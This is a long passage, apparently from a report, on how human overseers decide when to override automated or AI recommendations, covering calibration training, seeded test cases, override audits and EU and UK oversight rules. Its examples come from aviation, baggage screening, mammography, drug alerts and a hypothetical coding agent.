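The left-hand side is large when the system is reliable and overriding a sound recommendation is harmful. The right-hand side is how many times more likely overseers are to override a faulty recommendation than a sound one.

If one collision advisory in 100 is faulty and both kinds of error are equally serious, the left-hand side is 99. Even crews who overrode 90 per cent of faulty advisories and only 5 per cent of sound ones would have an H/F of 18. They would make 505 errors in 10,000 advisories, compared with 100 under the rule. The coding agent's proposals were faulty one time in ten, and a missed fault was nine times as serious as a needless block, so the left-hand side is 1. A skilled engineer who catches 84 per cent of faults and blocks 16 per cent of sound proposals has an H/F of about 5, so letting the engineer decide would be much better than approving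 everything.

Time pressure favours a rule because it gives overseers little chance to tell faulty recommendations from sound ones, which pushes H/F towards 1. The crews over Überlingen had about 35 seconds after the advisory, in the dark, with the aircraft closing at around 1,300 kilometres an hour. The Tupolev's crew could see the other aircraft's lights, but the BFU concluded that neither crew could have avoided the collision by sight. Private information, such as the allegation a caller makes to child protection staff, has the opposite effect.

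The rule also requires the consequences of a mistake to be known in advance and similar from case to case. In the Pennsylvania trial they varied greatly, because the same combination was needlessly dangerous for one patient and urgent treatment for another. Exceptions can help, but someone must decide when they apply. A pilot judging whether a manoeuvre would endanger the aircraft, or a doctor judging whether a need is urgent, is again using a personal threshold. Where overseers differ in skill, a common threshold can add to their errors, as Ana's cut-off did for Carla.

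Hard stops also seem to work better when they are rare. TechTarget describes a review of research on hard stops in which one study attributed clinicians' acceptance of them to their low frequency. Strom, quoted in HCPLive's *Do CPOE alerts do more harm than good*, would reserve them for situations with no alternative, such as an order for a pregnant woman to receive isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects.

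## Calibration training

Rules and hard stops take decisions away from overseers. *Calibration training* leaves the decisions with them and tries to bring their thresholds to a common standard through practice on cases with known answers. A company could train the engineers who review its coding agent in five steps:

1. The company collects past proposals whose effects it knows, for example 100 faulty ones and 100 sound ones.
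2. Each engineer approves or blocks every proposal alone.
3. Each engineer sees their own catch rate and false override rate beside a target.
4. The engineers discuss the proposals they disagreed about.
5. Some weeks later, they judge a new set of proposals, so that remembering the old ones doesn't help.

Suppose the company takes Ana's usual rates as the target. She catches 91 per cent of faults and blocks 26 per cent of sound proposals. Ben catches 98 per cent and blocks 57 per cent, and he can reach the target by requiring more evidence before he blocks a proposal. Carla catches 88 per cent and blocks 58 per cent. She cannot reach the target by changing her threshold, because she is less skilled at telling faulty proposals from sound ones.

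Overall rates can still hide pattern noise, as when an engineer is strict about deletions but lax about network access. Separate rates for each kind of proposal would reveal it, but the company would need enough practice cases of each kind.

### What training can change

Training can move people's thresholds, make those thresholds more alike, or improve people's skill. These effects look similar in a study that reports only one number.

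| Effect | What happens to the two rates | What a study must measure |
|---|---|---|
| Moved threshold | Catch rate and false override rate both rise, or both fall | Both rates, before and after |
| Higher skill | More catches without more false overrides, or fewer false overrides without fewer catches | Both rates, before and after |
| Smaller spread in thresholds | Individuals' cut-offs move closer together | Both rates for each person, before and after |

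Catch rates can converge even when thresholds do not. For example, two engineers with a d′ of 2 and thresholds of 1.5 and 1.0 catch 69 and 84 per cent of faults. If training lowers both thresholds by 1, they remain 0.5 apart, but the engineers now catch 93 and 98 per cent, and the gap between their catch rates shrinks from 15 points to 4. Their false override rates rise from 7 and 16 per cent to 31 and 50 per cent, and that gap widens from 9 points to 19.

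### Fictional threats in airport baggage

Most experience with this kind of training comes from people who read images without an AI's recommendation. They are not strictly overseers, but they also have to weigh missed faults against false alarms.

Airport security officers, or screeners, look for weapons and bombs in X-ray images of baggage. Real bombs almost never appear, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. Many airports therefore use *threat image projection*, in which software inserts a stored image of a threat into the X-ray of a real bag. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, puts the usual share at 1 to 4 per cent of bags. When a screener presses the button to report a threat, the software immediately shows whether it was fictional. Airports also use the results to check on their staff. Under EU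 rules, screeners who detect too few of the images must retrain and pass a test before they return to work, as Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these fictional threats, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The average detection rate rose and the differences between screeners shrank. Practice may have made screeners both better and more alike, but the differences could also have shrunk because the detection rate approached 90 per cent. Near the top of the scale, the spread in detection rates narrows even if screeners' thresholds stay equally far apart.

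The researchers had no usable false alarm rates, because the software counted every bag that a screener rejected, including those with too much liquid. The rise could therefore reflect lower thresholds rather than greater skill. It could also reflect familiarity with the images. The airport had two libraries of about 1,000 images each, with every threat shown from four angles, and a typical screener saw 345 images every six months. Over the full four years, a screener would have seen each threat that stayed in the libraries about five or six times. The study also had no comparison group without the fictional threats. The airport never stopped using them, so the data don't show how long any benefit would last without them.

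The scores predicted real performance to some extent. The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items, and screeners found 79 per cent of them in about 1,200 tests. A screener who scored one standard deviation above average on the fictional threats had nearly 1.5 times the odds of finding the item, which corresponds to a detection rate of about 85 per cent. It took about 100 images per screener before 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. By the last six months, when most screeners scored highly, it took nearly twice as many. Feedback to an overseer after 20 practice cases would therefore mostly reflect luck.

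Screeners also train on computers away from the checkpoint. Schwaninger and Hofer used signal detection theory to measure the effect of training that adapts to each screener's weaknesses, and found large gains in detection and faster responses. At two airports, screeners who had been much worse at detecting homemade bombs than guns became equally good at both after several months of such training, at about 20 minutes a week.

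Researchers who record both hit and false-alarm rates can still mistake a moved threshold for a change in skill if they use the wrong model. The usual measure of skill, d′, assumes that the evidence varies as much among harmless bags as among dangerous ones. Buser's thesis cites several studies in which it varied more among dangerous bags, and recommends a different measure, d_a. With the degree of inequality found in those studies, if training led a screener to lower their threshold until false alarms rose from 2 to 16 per cent, their d′ would fall by about 0.4 even if their skill hadn't changed.

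### Whether seeding targets improves detection

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of inserted targets by asking 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls. Only 10 per cent of the ordinary displays contained a T. For about half of the students, the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays, each containing a T and followed by feedback. The other students saw their extra displays in a single block, and half of those displays contained a T. Both methods raised the share of Ts that students found in the ordinary displays, without increasing false alarms.

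Becker and colleagues conclude that skill improved but the threshold did not change. False alarms were so rare (about 1 per cent) that a small shift in the threshold would have been hard to detect, but eye tracking in a later experiment with 32 students supports their conclusion. With the extra displays, the share of targets that students never looked at fell from 17.8 to 12.5 per cent, while the share they looked at but failed to recognise did not change significantly. The students searched in better places, and there was no sign that they had become more willing to call something a target.

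When students had to find either a T or an O and the extra displays contained only one of these letters, they improved only at finding that letter. A company that trained its engineers only on dangerous deletions might leave them no better at noticing a command that leaks passwords. A further experiment suggested that the extra displays work by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone does not explain the improvement. If so, the improvement may fade once the extra cases stop. Becker and colleagues measured it only within a single session.

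### Test sets in breast screening

Readers of breast X-rays decide which women to recall for further tests. They learn slowly from real cases because cancer is rare, at about 8 to 15 cases per 1,000 women screened in rich countries. *Look how far we have come*, an article about training for these readers, notes that clinical audits can take years to gather enough data to classify a reader's performance. Test sets let readers assess many cases of known cancer in one sitting.

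Every reader in the British screening programme must take part in PERFORMS (Personal Performance in Mammographic Screening), which issues a set of 60 cases twice a year. Readers get the right answers after finishing a set and can later compare their results with their peers'. In October 2021, the organisers added an optional set meant to reduce unnecessary recalls, with cases that showed features readers could safely leave alone. In the conference abstracts *Symposium Mammographicum 2023*, Chen, James and colleagues (2023) compared 317 readers' results on regular sets before and after the optional one.

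| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cases recalled | 37.1% | 34.5% |
| Cases correctly returned to normal screening | 83.3% | 88.0% |

Fewer recalls could mean that readers now required more evidence, in which case they would also have missed more cancers. The abstract gives no miss rate, but these figures allow a rough check. If 30 to 50 per cent of the cases in both regular sets needed a recall, the share of those cases that readers recalled changed very little, by between a fall of half a percentage point and a rise of 2 points. Unnecessary recalls fell from 16.7 to 12.0 per cent. Making fewer unnecessary recalls while still recalling almost the same share of the cases that needed it would mean that readers had become more skilled.

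The later set may also have been easier. Chen, James and colleagues do not compare these readers with others who skipped the optional set, so they can't rule this out. They also report no figures on whether readers became more alike, and they tested the readers only once afterwards, so it is unknown how long any gain lasts.

Scores on the test sets predict real performance only weakly. Among 452 readers in England between 2013 and 2016, the correlation between test and real screening results was 0.18 for cancer detection rates and 0.15 for recall rates. A decision to recall has no consequences in a test, and readers recalled 37 per cent of test cases but only 5 per cent of real women. The tests were more useful for identifying weak readers. The 56 readers with markedly poor test results found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.9 for the other readers, but recalled about as many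 women, which suggests lower skill.

In *British Society of Breast Radiology* (2019), Chen, James and colleagues compared 447 readers' results in real screening with the area under their ROC curve in the tests, which measures skill regardless of where a reader sets the threshold. Readers who found many cancers in screening, including those who also recalled many healthy women, scored higher than readers who found few cancers and recalled many healthy women. Like Mohan and colleagues' simulation for emergency physicians, the tests seem better at identifying who is skilled than at predicting who will be strict at work.

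A smaller study, *Test-set results can predict participants' development in breast-screen cancer detection*, compared 41 readers' cancer detection rates in two periods around the first year they took test sets. Readers whose rates rose most tended to have caught more cancers in the test (a correlation of 0.69) but also to have raised more false alarms, as people with lower thresholds do. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that the training caused anyone's improvement.

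### Practice with an AI that makes mistakes

An overseer of AI has to judge both the case and how far to rely on the AI's recommendation. Practice on cases alone may not teach the second skill, and practice with an AI that is always right might even teach people to defer to it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 breast X-rays with suggestions they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the AI's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of the X-rays correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. Because every radiologist began with the ten correct suggestions, the experiment can't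 show whether early errors would have made them more careful.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicians notice when an AI that has been working well begins to fail. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. The participants had read that the AI was 96 per cent accurate, but the researchers had set its answers by hand. It was right nine times in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and never in the last. In the last block, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

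Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half had to give their own answer first and could revise it after seeing the AI's. Psychologists call the second procedure cognitive forcing. It should stop the AI's answer from becoming the starting point for a person's thinking.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. In the first block, they would have done better by accepting every AI recommendation. In the other three blocks, they beat the AI but did worse than people in the judge-first group did before seeing the AI's answers. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

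Judging first did not help. Every recommendation in the last block was faulty, so accuracy there equals the catch rate, which was 52 per cent in the judge-first group and 65 per cent in the other. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 14 points either way on that difference, so judging first may not have done any harm, but a large benefit in that block is unlikely.

People in the judge-first group classified the sounds about equally well in all four blocks before they saw the AI's answer. They could still hear what was wrong but gave up correct answers after the AI disagreed, which suggests a high override threshold more than a lack of skill. Their confidence in their first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, and Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves instead of the system.

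Deferring to the AI was reasonable if the physicians believed the accuracy figure they had read. Suppose a physician is right 80 per cent of the time alone and thinks the AI is right 96 per cent of the time. When they disagree, the odds are 6 to 1 that the AI is right. However, the physician should expect to disagree with it in only about two cases out of ten. With an AI that is always wrong, the same physician would disagree in about eight out of ten. Training could teach overseers to count their disagreements with the AI and report a sudden rise. Overseers could keep this count if they committed to their own answer before seeing the AI's.

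Differences between participants also became much larger when the AI failed. In the first block, individual accuracy had a standard deviation of 11 points, no more than chance would produce with ten cases each. In the last block it was 25 points, of which chance would produce only about 16 on its own. The participants' underlying catch rates therefore had a standard deviation of about 20 points. A hospital that watched these people only while the AI worked well would not have known that some would catch far more of the AI's failures than others. Part of this spread may come from the mismatched pictures, which would have confused people who relied on them more than people who relied on the sound.

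The blocks always came in the same order, the AI deteriorated faster than most real systems would, and the experiment included no training. Schlicker and colleagues call for research on training that clearly specifies the overseer's role. A useful trial would randomly assign overseers to practise with an AI that makes realistic mistakes or one that makes none, give both groups feedback, and test them unannounced some months later. It would need to record both rates for each person. Until someone runs such a trial, the case for training overseers on an AI's errors rests mainly on these experiments, which show the problem, and on results from people who read images without AI.

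### Problems with the answers and the cases

Calibration training needs correct answers to compare decisions against, and some of those answers are open to dispute. A biopsy can settle whether a woman had cancer, but whether a harmless shadow deserved a second look is a matter of opinion. The emergency physicians Mohan and colleagues studied may have disagreed with the official guidelines rather than misjudged their patients.

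Feedback on outcomes can also train engineers to approve proposals they should block. At the costs used for Ana and Carla, an engineer should block any proposal with more than about a 5 per cent chance of being faulty. If an engineer correctly blocks proposals with a 10 per cent chance, nine out of ten will turn out to have been harmless. If the company marks each of those as a mistake, the engineer will probably learn to let such proposals through. Comparing the engineer's two rates with a target avoids this, as long as the target reflects the real costs.

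Faults are far more common in practice sets than in real work, because practising on a realistic mix would take too long. When half of the proposals in a set are faulty, Ana's best cut-off is about −0.45, compared with 0.65 in her normal work, where one in ten is faulty. If she kept the practice cut-off afterwards, she would block 67 per cent of sound proposals instead of 26, and the total cost of her errors would rise from 391 to about 620. Trainers can reduce this risk by telling people how common faults are in the practice set and in real work, or by ending with a round that has a realistic mix.

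The cases may look artificial too. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 airport images into which software had inserted fictional threats. After correcting for how they chose the images, the researchers found that 34 per cent showed a visible flaw or an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65 per cent for threats placed among loose items in a tray and 8 per cent for threats placed in a bag. Screeners could learn to recognise the software's mistakes instead of the threats. An engineer could likewise learn to spot invented commands that no real agent would propose.

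Finally, a group can agree on a bad standard. If the most senior engineer is too lenient, discussing disagreements may make the others lenient too, and their thresholds will then look consistent. Discussion can also discourage people from using what only they know. An engineer who blocks a deletion in a practice case because backups often fail on that server is marked wrong under the answer key, but at work the same knowledge could save the files. Trainers should ask for the reasons behind unusual decisions before correcting them, and change the answer key when the reasons are good.

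## Auditing overrides

An engineer can finish training with a sensible override threshold and drift away from it within months. To notice the drift, the company has to check decisions from everyday work. It can collect four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Override log | How often each overseer overrides | Whether the overrides were right, and which accepted recommendations were faulty |
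| Expert review of overrides | The share of overrides that were appropriate | Faulty recommendations that the overseer accepted |
| Seeded cases | Each overseer's catch rate on known faults | Kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant |
| Noise audit (several overseers judge the same cases) | How far overseers disagree | Who is right, and errors that everyone shares |

### What an override log leaves out

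The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, tells organisations in *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, to log each time a reviewer overrides an AI's decision, with the reasons. Such a log omits faulty recommendations that the reviewer accepted. Some software, including Boston's prescribing system, also records acceptances but doesn't mark which were mistakes.

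A low override rate can result from good oversight or from none. The EDPS cites an external audit which found that police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, in 95 per cent of cases. Officers who checked every recommendation carefully would produce that rate if the system were wrong about one time in twenty, but so would officers who checked none and changed one in twenty at random.

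Suppose a company asks experts to check every block by Ana, Ben, Carla and Dan, the engineers who each reviewed 1,000 proposals from a coding agent. The experts would find that 28 per cent of Ana's blocks stopped a fault, compared with 16 per cent of Ben's, 14 per cent of Carla's and 16 per cent of Dan's. Ana's figure is low because, given what missed faults and needless blocks cost the company, an engineer should block many proposals that turn out to be harmless. The other three figures are almost identical, although Ben is as skilled as Ana and Carla is much less skilled. The experts should therefore judge whether each block was reasonable given what the engineer could see, as well as whether the proposal was faulty.

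The experts also have to check accepted proposals to find missed faults, which is slow when faults are rare. Ana accepted 678 proposals, of which 9 were faulty, and Carla accepted 393, of which 12 were faulty. A random sample of 100 from each would contain about one fault for Ana and three for Carla, and chance could easily create or erase a difference that small. A reliable comparison would require checking more than 1,100 accepted proposals from each engineer.

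The EDPS suggests reviewing a larger share of outputs that are high-risk or in which the system has low confidence. Auditors who do this find more faults per hour, but they have to weight the results to estimate an overall catch rate. The EDPS also warns that sampling finds errors only after they have taken effect, and that people whose cases fall outside the sample may never learn of a mistake.

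### Expert reviews of drug warnings

Most of the evidence on whether overrides are appropriate comes from hospitals and clinics. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covers 23 studies of overridden drug warnings. Average override rates ranged from 46 to 96 per cent. In the 15 studies that also reported how many overrides were appropriate, the share ranged from 29 to 100 per cent.

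Much of that range comes from differences between kinds of warning. Reviewers approved most overrides of allergy warnings but at most 57 per cent of overrides of warnings about drugs for older patients. A doctor who receives many allergy warnings will therefore have a better record than an equally careful colleague in geriatrics, so auditors should compare people on the same kind of warning. The published ranges are only a rough guide, however. Poly and colleagues give 27 to 87.5 per cent for kidney warnings, but their table includes a study with a figure of 12 per cent.

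Where two people reviewed the same overrides, they nearly always agreed. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The studies reported values between 0.79 and 0.97. If two reviewers each approve 68 per cent of overrides, they will agree on about 56 per cent of cases by chance. A kappa of 0.84 would then mean that they agree on about 93 per cent.

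These high values show only that the reviewers applied the same criteria. In the studies Poly and colleagues collected, teams wrote the criteria themselves and revised them until everyone agreed. Reviewers at another hospital with different criteria could agree with each other just as well and still reach quite different verdicts on the same overrides.

### The 62 heaviest overriders

If frequent overriding were a sign of carelessness, the prescribers who override most should have poor reasons for it. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) examined such a group, starting with 24,849 warnings about drug interactions at 36 primary care practices in the Boston area between 2009 and 2011. Prescribers overrode 60 per cent of these warnings, even though the hospitals had already removed many needless ones and those that remained concerned interactions likely to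 cause serious injury.

The researchers selected the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates among those who had received at least 20 warnings, then drew eight of each prescriber's overrides at random. A physician and a pharmacist checked the 496 overrides against published evidence about each drug combination and judged 338 (68.2 per cent) appropriate.

So heavy overriding is not in itself misuse, and a manager who disciplined these 62 people for their rates would mostly be punishing sound decisions. Among bail judges, too, those with good and poor judgement overrode at similar rates. But nearly a third of the overrides exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. Slight and colleagues did not review prescribers with low override rates, so we don't know whether the heavy overriders' decisions were better or worse than average. At the same error rate, more overrides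 also produce more errors. If 32 per cent of overrides are inappropriate, a doctor who dismisses 90 warnings makes about 29 bad decisions, compared with about 14 for one who dismisses 45.

Eight overrides are too few to judge an individual prescriber. If 68 per cent of a prescriber's overrides are appropriate, the margin of error is about 32 percentage points either way. Thirty-seven of the 62 prescribers had at least three inappropriate overrides out of eight, but chance alone would have produced about 31 if all of them had been equally careful.

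Reviewers judged 76 per cent of the overrides by female doctors appropriate, compared with 56 per cent of those by male doctors. The male doctors may have been less careful, but differences in their patients could also explain part of the gap. The reviewers counted any override that combined sildenafil (Viagra) with the prostate drug tamsulosin as inappropriate, and male doctors may see more of the men who take both.

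### Reasons on the screen and actions in the chart

The software made prescribers choose a reason for each override, and Slight and colleagues compared those reasons with what happened next. The most common reason was "will monitor as recommended". Among the 121 appropriate overrides with that reason, only 43 (35.5 per cent) had the promised monitoring recorded in the patient's chart.

A missing reason was equally uninformative. In 80 cases prescribers chose "other" and typed nothing, but the charts contained a plausible reason for 70 of them, often that the patient had taken both drugs before. An auditor who trusted the log would have credited many doctors with monitoring they never did and suspected others who had a good reason.

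The share of overrides judged appropriate depends on whether reviewers check that the prescriber followed through. Prescribers carried out the intended action in 214 of the 338 cases that passed the first screening. Counting only those 214 as appropriate lowers the figure for the whole sample from 68 to 43 per cent.

Poly and colleagues' table contains an even larger gap. It lists another study of interaction warnings from the same Boston network and the same three years. That study also found an override rate of 60 per cent, but judged only 12 per cent of overrides appropriate. The 12 per cent figure may be a copying error, since it is also the study's figure for kidney warnings. If it is correct, two teams reviewed much the same decisions and came to opposite conclusions.

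### Noise audits

A noise audit measures only how often overseers disagree about the same cases, so it doesn't require a definition of what is appropriate and works even where no correct answer exists. The EDPS gives the example of toxic language, on which communities reasonably differ, and says that operators need guidance on what counts as a good decision in such tasks.

Even people with identical standards sometimes disagree. If two engineers both have Ana's skill and threshold but notice different things about a proposal, so that their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 36 per cent of proposals. Ana and Ben, whose thresholds differ, will disagree on about 49 per cent. The direction of the disagreements is more informative than their number. Each of the two identical engineers will be the stricter one in half of their disagreements, while Ben will block the proposal in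 about four out of five of his disagreements with Ana.

Carla would get almost the same result as Ben. She also disagrees with Ana on about half of all proposals and is stricter than Ana in nearly four out of five of those disagreements, even though her threshold matches the company's costs and her problem is a lack of skill. A noise audit can show that engineers differ, but the company needs cases with known answers to find out why.

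If an auditor treats the majority view as correct, the best-informed engineer can look like the worst. An engineer who remembers that last week's backup failed will block a deletion that everyone else allows, and will get a lower score for it. Engineers who all trust the same misleading summary may all be wrong even though they agree perfectly.

Auditors can measure occasion noise by showing people a few of the same cases again some weeks later and seeing how their answers change. A single round would mix up this noise with lasting differences between people.

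### How many seeded cases an audit needs

In a seeded case, the auditor plants a faulty recommendation among real ones and makes sure that it cannot take effect if the overseer accepts it. Unlike a log, this gives the auditor a known fault that the overseer had the chance to catch. Blocking the recommendation is fairly easy with a coding agent, because the software can discard the command. In a hospital, a doctor who follows a planted false warning may withhold a drug that the patient needs, so auditors would have to use fictional patients or step in immediately.

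The number of seeded faults determines what the auditor can conclude. Suppose one engineer really catches 60 per cent of faults and another 80 per cent. The auditor wants no more than a 5 per cent risk of declaring a difference between two equally good engineers, and an 80 per cent chance of detecting this one. Those two requirements correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 on the normal distribution. With p₁ and p₂ for the two catch rates, each engineer needs

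n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

faults, which gives

n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.16) / 0.04 ≈ 78,

or roughly 80. Telling 70 per cent from 80 per cent would take about 290 each. Checking one engineer against a fixed standard is cheaper, because the standard has no sampling error of its own. About 36 faults are enough to tell an engineer who catches 60 per cent from a required 80.

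Planting 80 faults takes a long time. At a seeding rate of 2 per cent, which is typical of airport baggage screening, an overseer would have to handle 4,000 recommendations to see 80 seeded faults. The typical doctor in the Seoul study received about 37 warnings a week and would need more than two years to reach that number. Override rates in that hospital rose noticeably within 18 months, so the audit would average over the change it was meant to detect.

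Planting faults more often speeds up the audit but changes the behaviour under study. If planted faults made up 10 per cent of all proposals, on top of the real ones, about one in five proposals Ana saw would be faulty. If she noticed and adjusted her cut-off, she would catch 96 per cent of faults instead of 91 and block 39 per cent of sound proposals instead of 26. The company would then overestimate how many faults she stops when nobody is planting any.

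Seeded faults measure only the catch rate. Auditors can measure the false override rate by having experts review the engineer's real blocks or by seeding proposals known to be sound.

The ICO's options include a different kind of test, called "mystery shopping". When a reviewer disagrees with the AI, the organisation supplies deliberately misleading information to see whether the reviewer's input is meaningful. This checks whether people hold to a correct override under pressure. The scripted nurse in Festor and colleagues' intensive care simulation served the same purpose. The test provides little evidence of whether people notice faults in the first place.

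### Pooling results

Auditors need fewer cases per person if they combine results across people. Suppose 50 engineers each see 20 seeded faults and catch 70 per cent on average, and their true catch rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. From the 1,000 combined results, auditors can estimate the group's average catch rate to within about 4 percentage points.

Individual scores are much less reliable, because with 20 faults each, chance accounts for as much of the variance in scores as ability does. The best estimate for an engineer who caught 10 of the 20 is therefore 60 per cent, halfway between that score and the group's average. With 80 faults each, chance accounts for only a fifth of the variance, and the estimate for an engineer who caught half of them is 54 per cent. Statisticians call this adjustment towards the average partial pooling, and the Boston researchers'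 random effects models do the same.

Without such an adjustment, a company will accuse some engineers because of chance results. If all 50 engineers exactly met the required catch rate and the auditor tested each one separately at the 5 per cent level, two or three would appear to differ from it by chance.

Pooling different kinds of fault can hide pattern noise, and a team-wide average hides a single reviewer who approves everything, unless that reviewer handles a large share of the cases.

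### Feedback and the pull of the average

The obvious use for audit results is to show overseers how they compare with their colleagues. British breast-screening readers already get such comparisons, but alongside practice cases, so it is unclear how much the comparisons contributed to the fall in their unnecessary recalls. A trial could measure this effect by randomly assigning some overseers to see their colleagues' results alongside their own and others to see only their own, then comparing the two groups' catch rates and false override rates.

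Comparing override rates alone could make oversight worse. Ana blocks 322 proposals in 1,000 and the other three engineers block 607 each, so Ana stands out against the average of 536. If she lowered her cut-off to match the average, she would catch about 7 more faults but block about 210 more sound proposals, and the total cost of her errors would rise from 391 to about 480. Ben would improve by moving towards the average. Carla would do about as well as before, and her lack of skill would remain. A target based on the company's costs and each engineer's skill would not require Ana to change.

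People who know their override rate is being monitored can also adjust it without improving their judgement. An engineer who blocked every third proposal unread would override about as often as Ana and look nearly identical to her in an override log, but would catch 33 faults in 100, compared with Ana's 91.

The EDPS describes two public systems in which pressure from management distorted reviewers' decisions. Poland's employment service used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers could change the category, but some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. However, targets rewarded the number of notices issued, and many employees processed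 them without a proper review. Neither case involved an audit of override thresholds, but both show that reviewers can readily give up their own judgement when managers discourage overrides or reward output.

Seeded cases are harder to game than override rates if overseers cannot recognise them, because overseers can score well on both kinds of error only by telling faulty proposals from sound ones. Records of how people work can also help. In its recruitment findings, the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes managers who studied the applicants a tool had rated green but only glanced at those rated red before rejecting them. The log would show a human decision in every case, but a record of which applications the managers opened would show the difference in scrutiny.

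### What the rules require

The main European text is the EU's AI Act. Its Articles 14 and 26 cover human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. As adopted in 2024, Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months.

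Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. The requirements now start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems such as recruitment tools, under the amended *Article 113*. They start on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

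Even then, the two articles will not require an organisation to check whether its overseers apply similar thresholds. The nearest provision concerns remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This protects against one lenient reviewer in a single case but does not limit how much reviewers may differ. The minimum period for keeping logs, six months, is also short for an audit. A doctor with 37 warnings a week would see about 960 in that time, and at a seeding rate of 2 per cent only 19 of them would be test cases.

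The EDPS's 2025 paper recommends regular external audits of how far operators depend on a system. For critical decisions, it recommends a "four-eyes principle", under which a second person either checks the first person's decision or judges the case independently. It also calls for standard measures of how well human oversight performs. Agreement between operators would be a natural measure, but the paper sets no standard for it. The paper has no legal force and expressly offers no legal interpretation.

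New UK rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026 (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). Organisations must apply legal safeguards when a significant decision about a person is made without meaningful human involvement. The ICO's draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) states that, for involvement to be meaningful, the reviewer should assess the decision before it takes effect, have the authority to change it, understand the system and consider the relevant facts. The reviewer has to do this for every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because an unchecked decision has had no human involvement.

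According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the draft dates from March 2026 and the older guidance applies until the ICO completes its consultation. An ICO report on online advertising (2026) still described the new guidance as forthcoming on 13 November.

When the ICO writes about consistency, it mostly means that every candidate should get meaningful human involvement. In its recruitment findings, it criticises employers whose managers consider some applicants properly but reject others on the score alone. Two managers who both read every application would meet this standard even if one needed far more evidence than the other to override the tool.

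The audit toolkit comes closer by suggesting standard procedures and checklists to help reviewers assess AI outputs consistently, but only as an option to consider. The measures that the ICO does expect include a process for reviewing decisions again, for example "if there is one rogue human reviewer". An organisation would first have to discover that it had such a reviewer, and the override log called for in the toolkit could easily miss one who accepts every output, since they would never appear in it.
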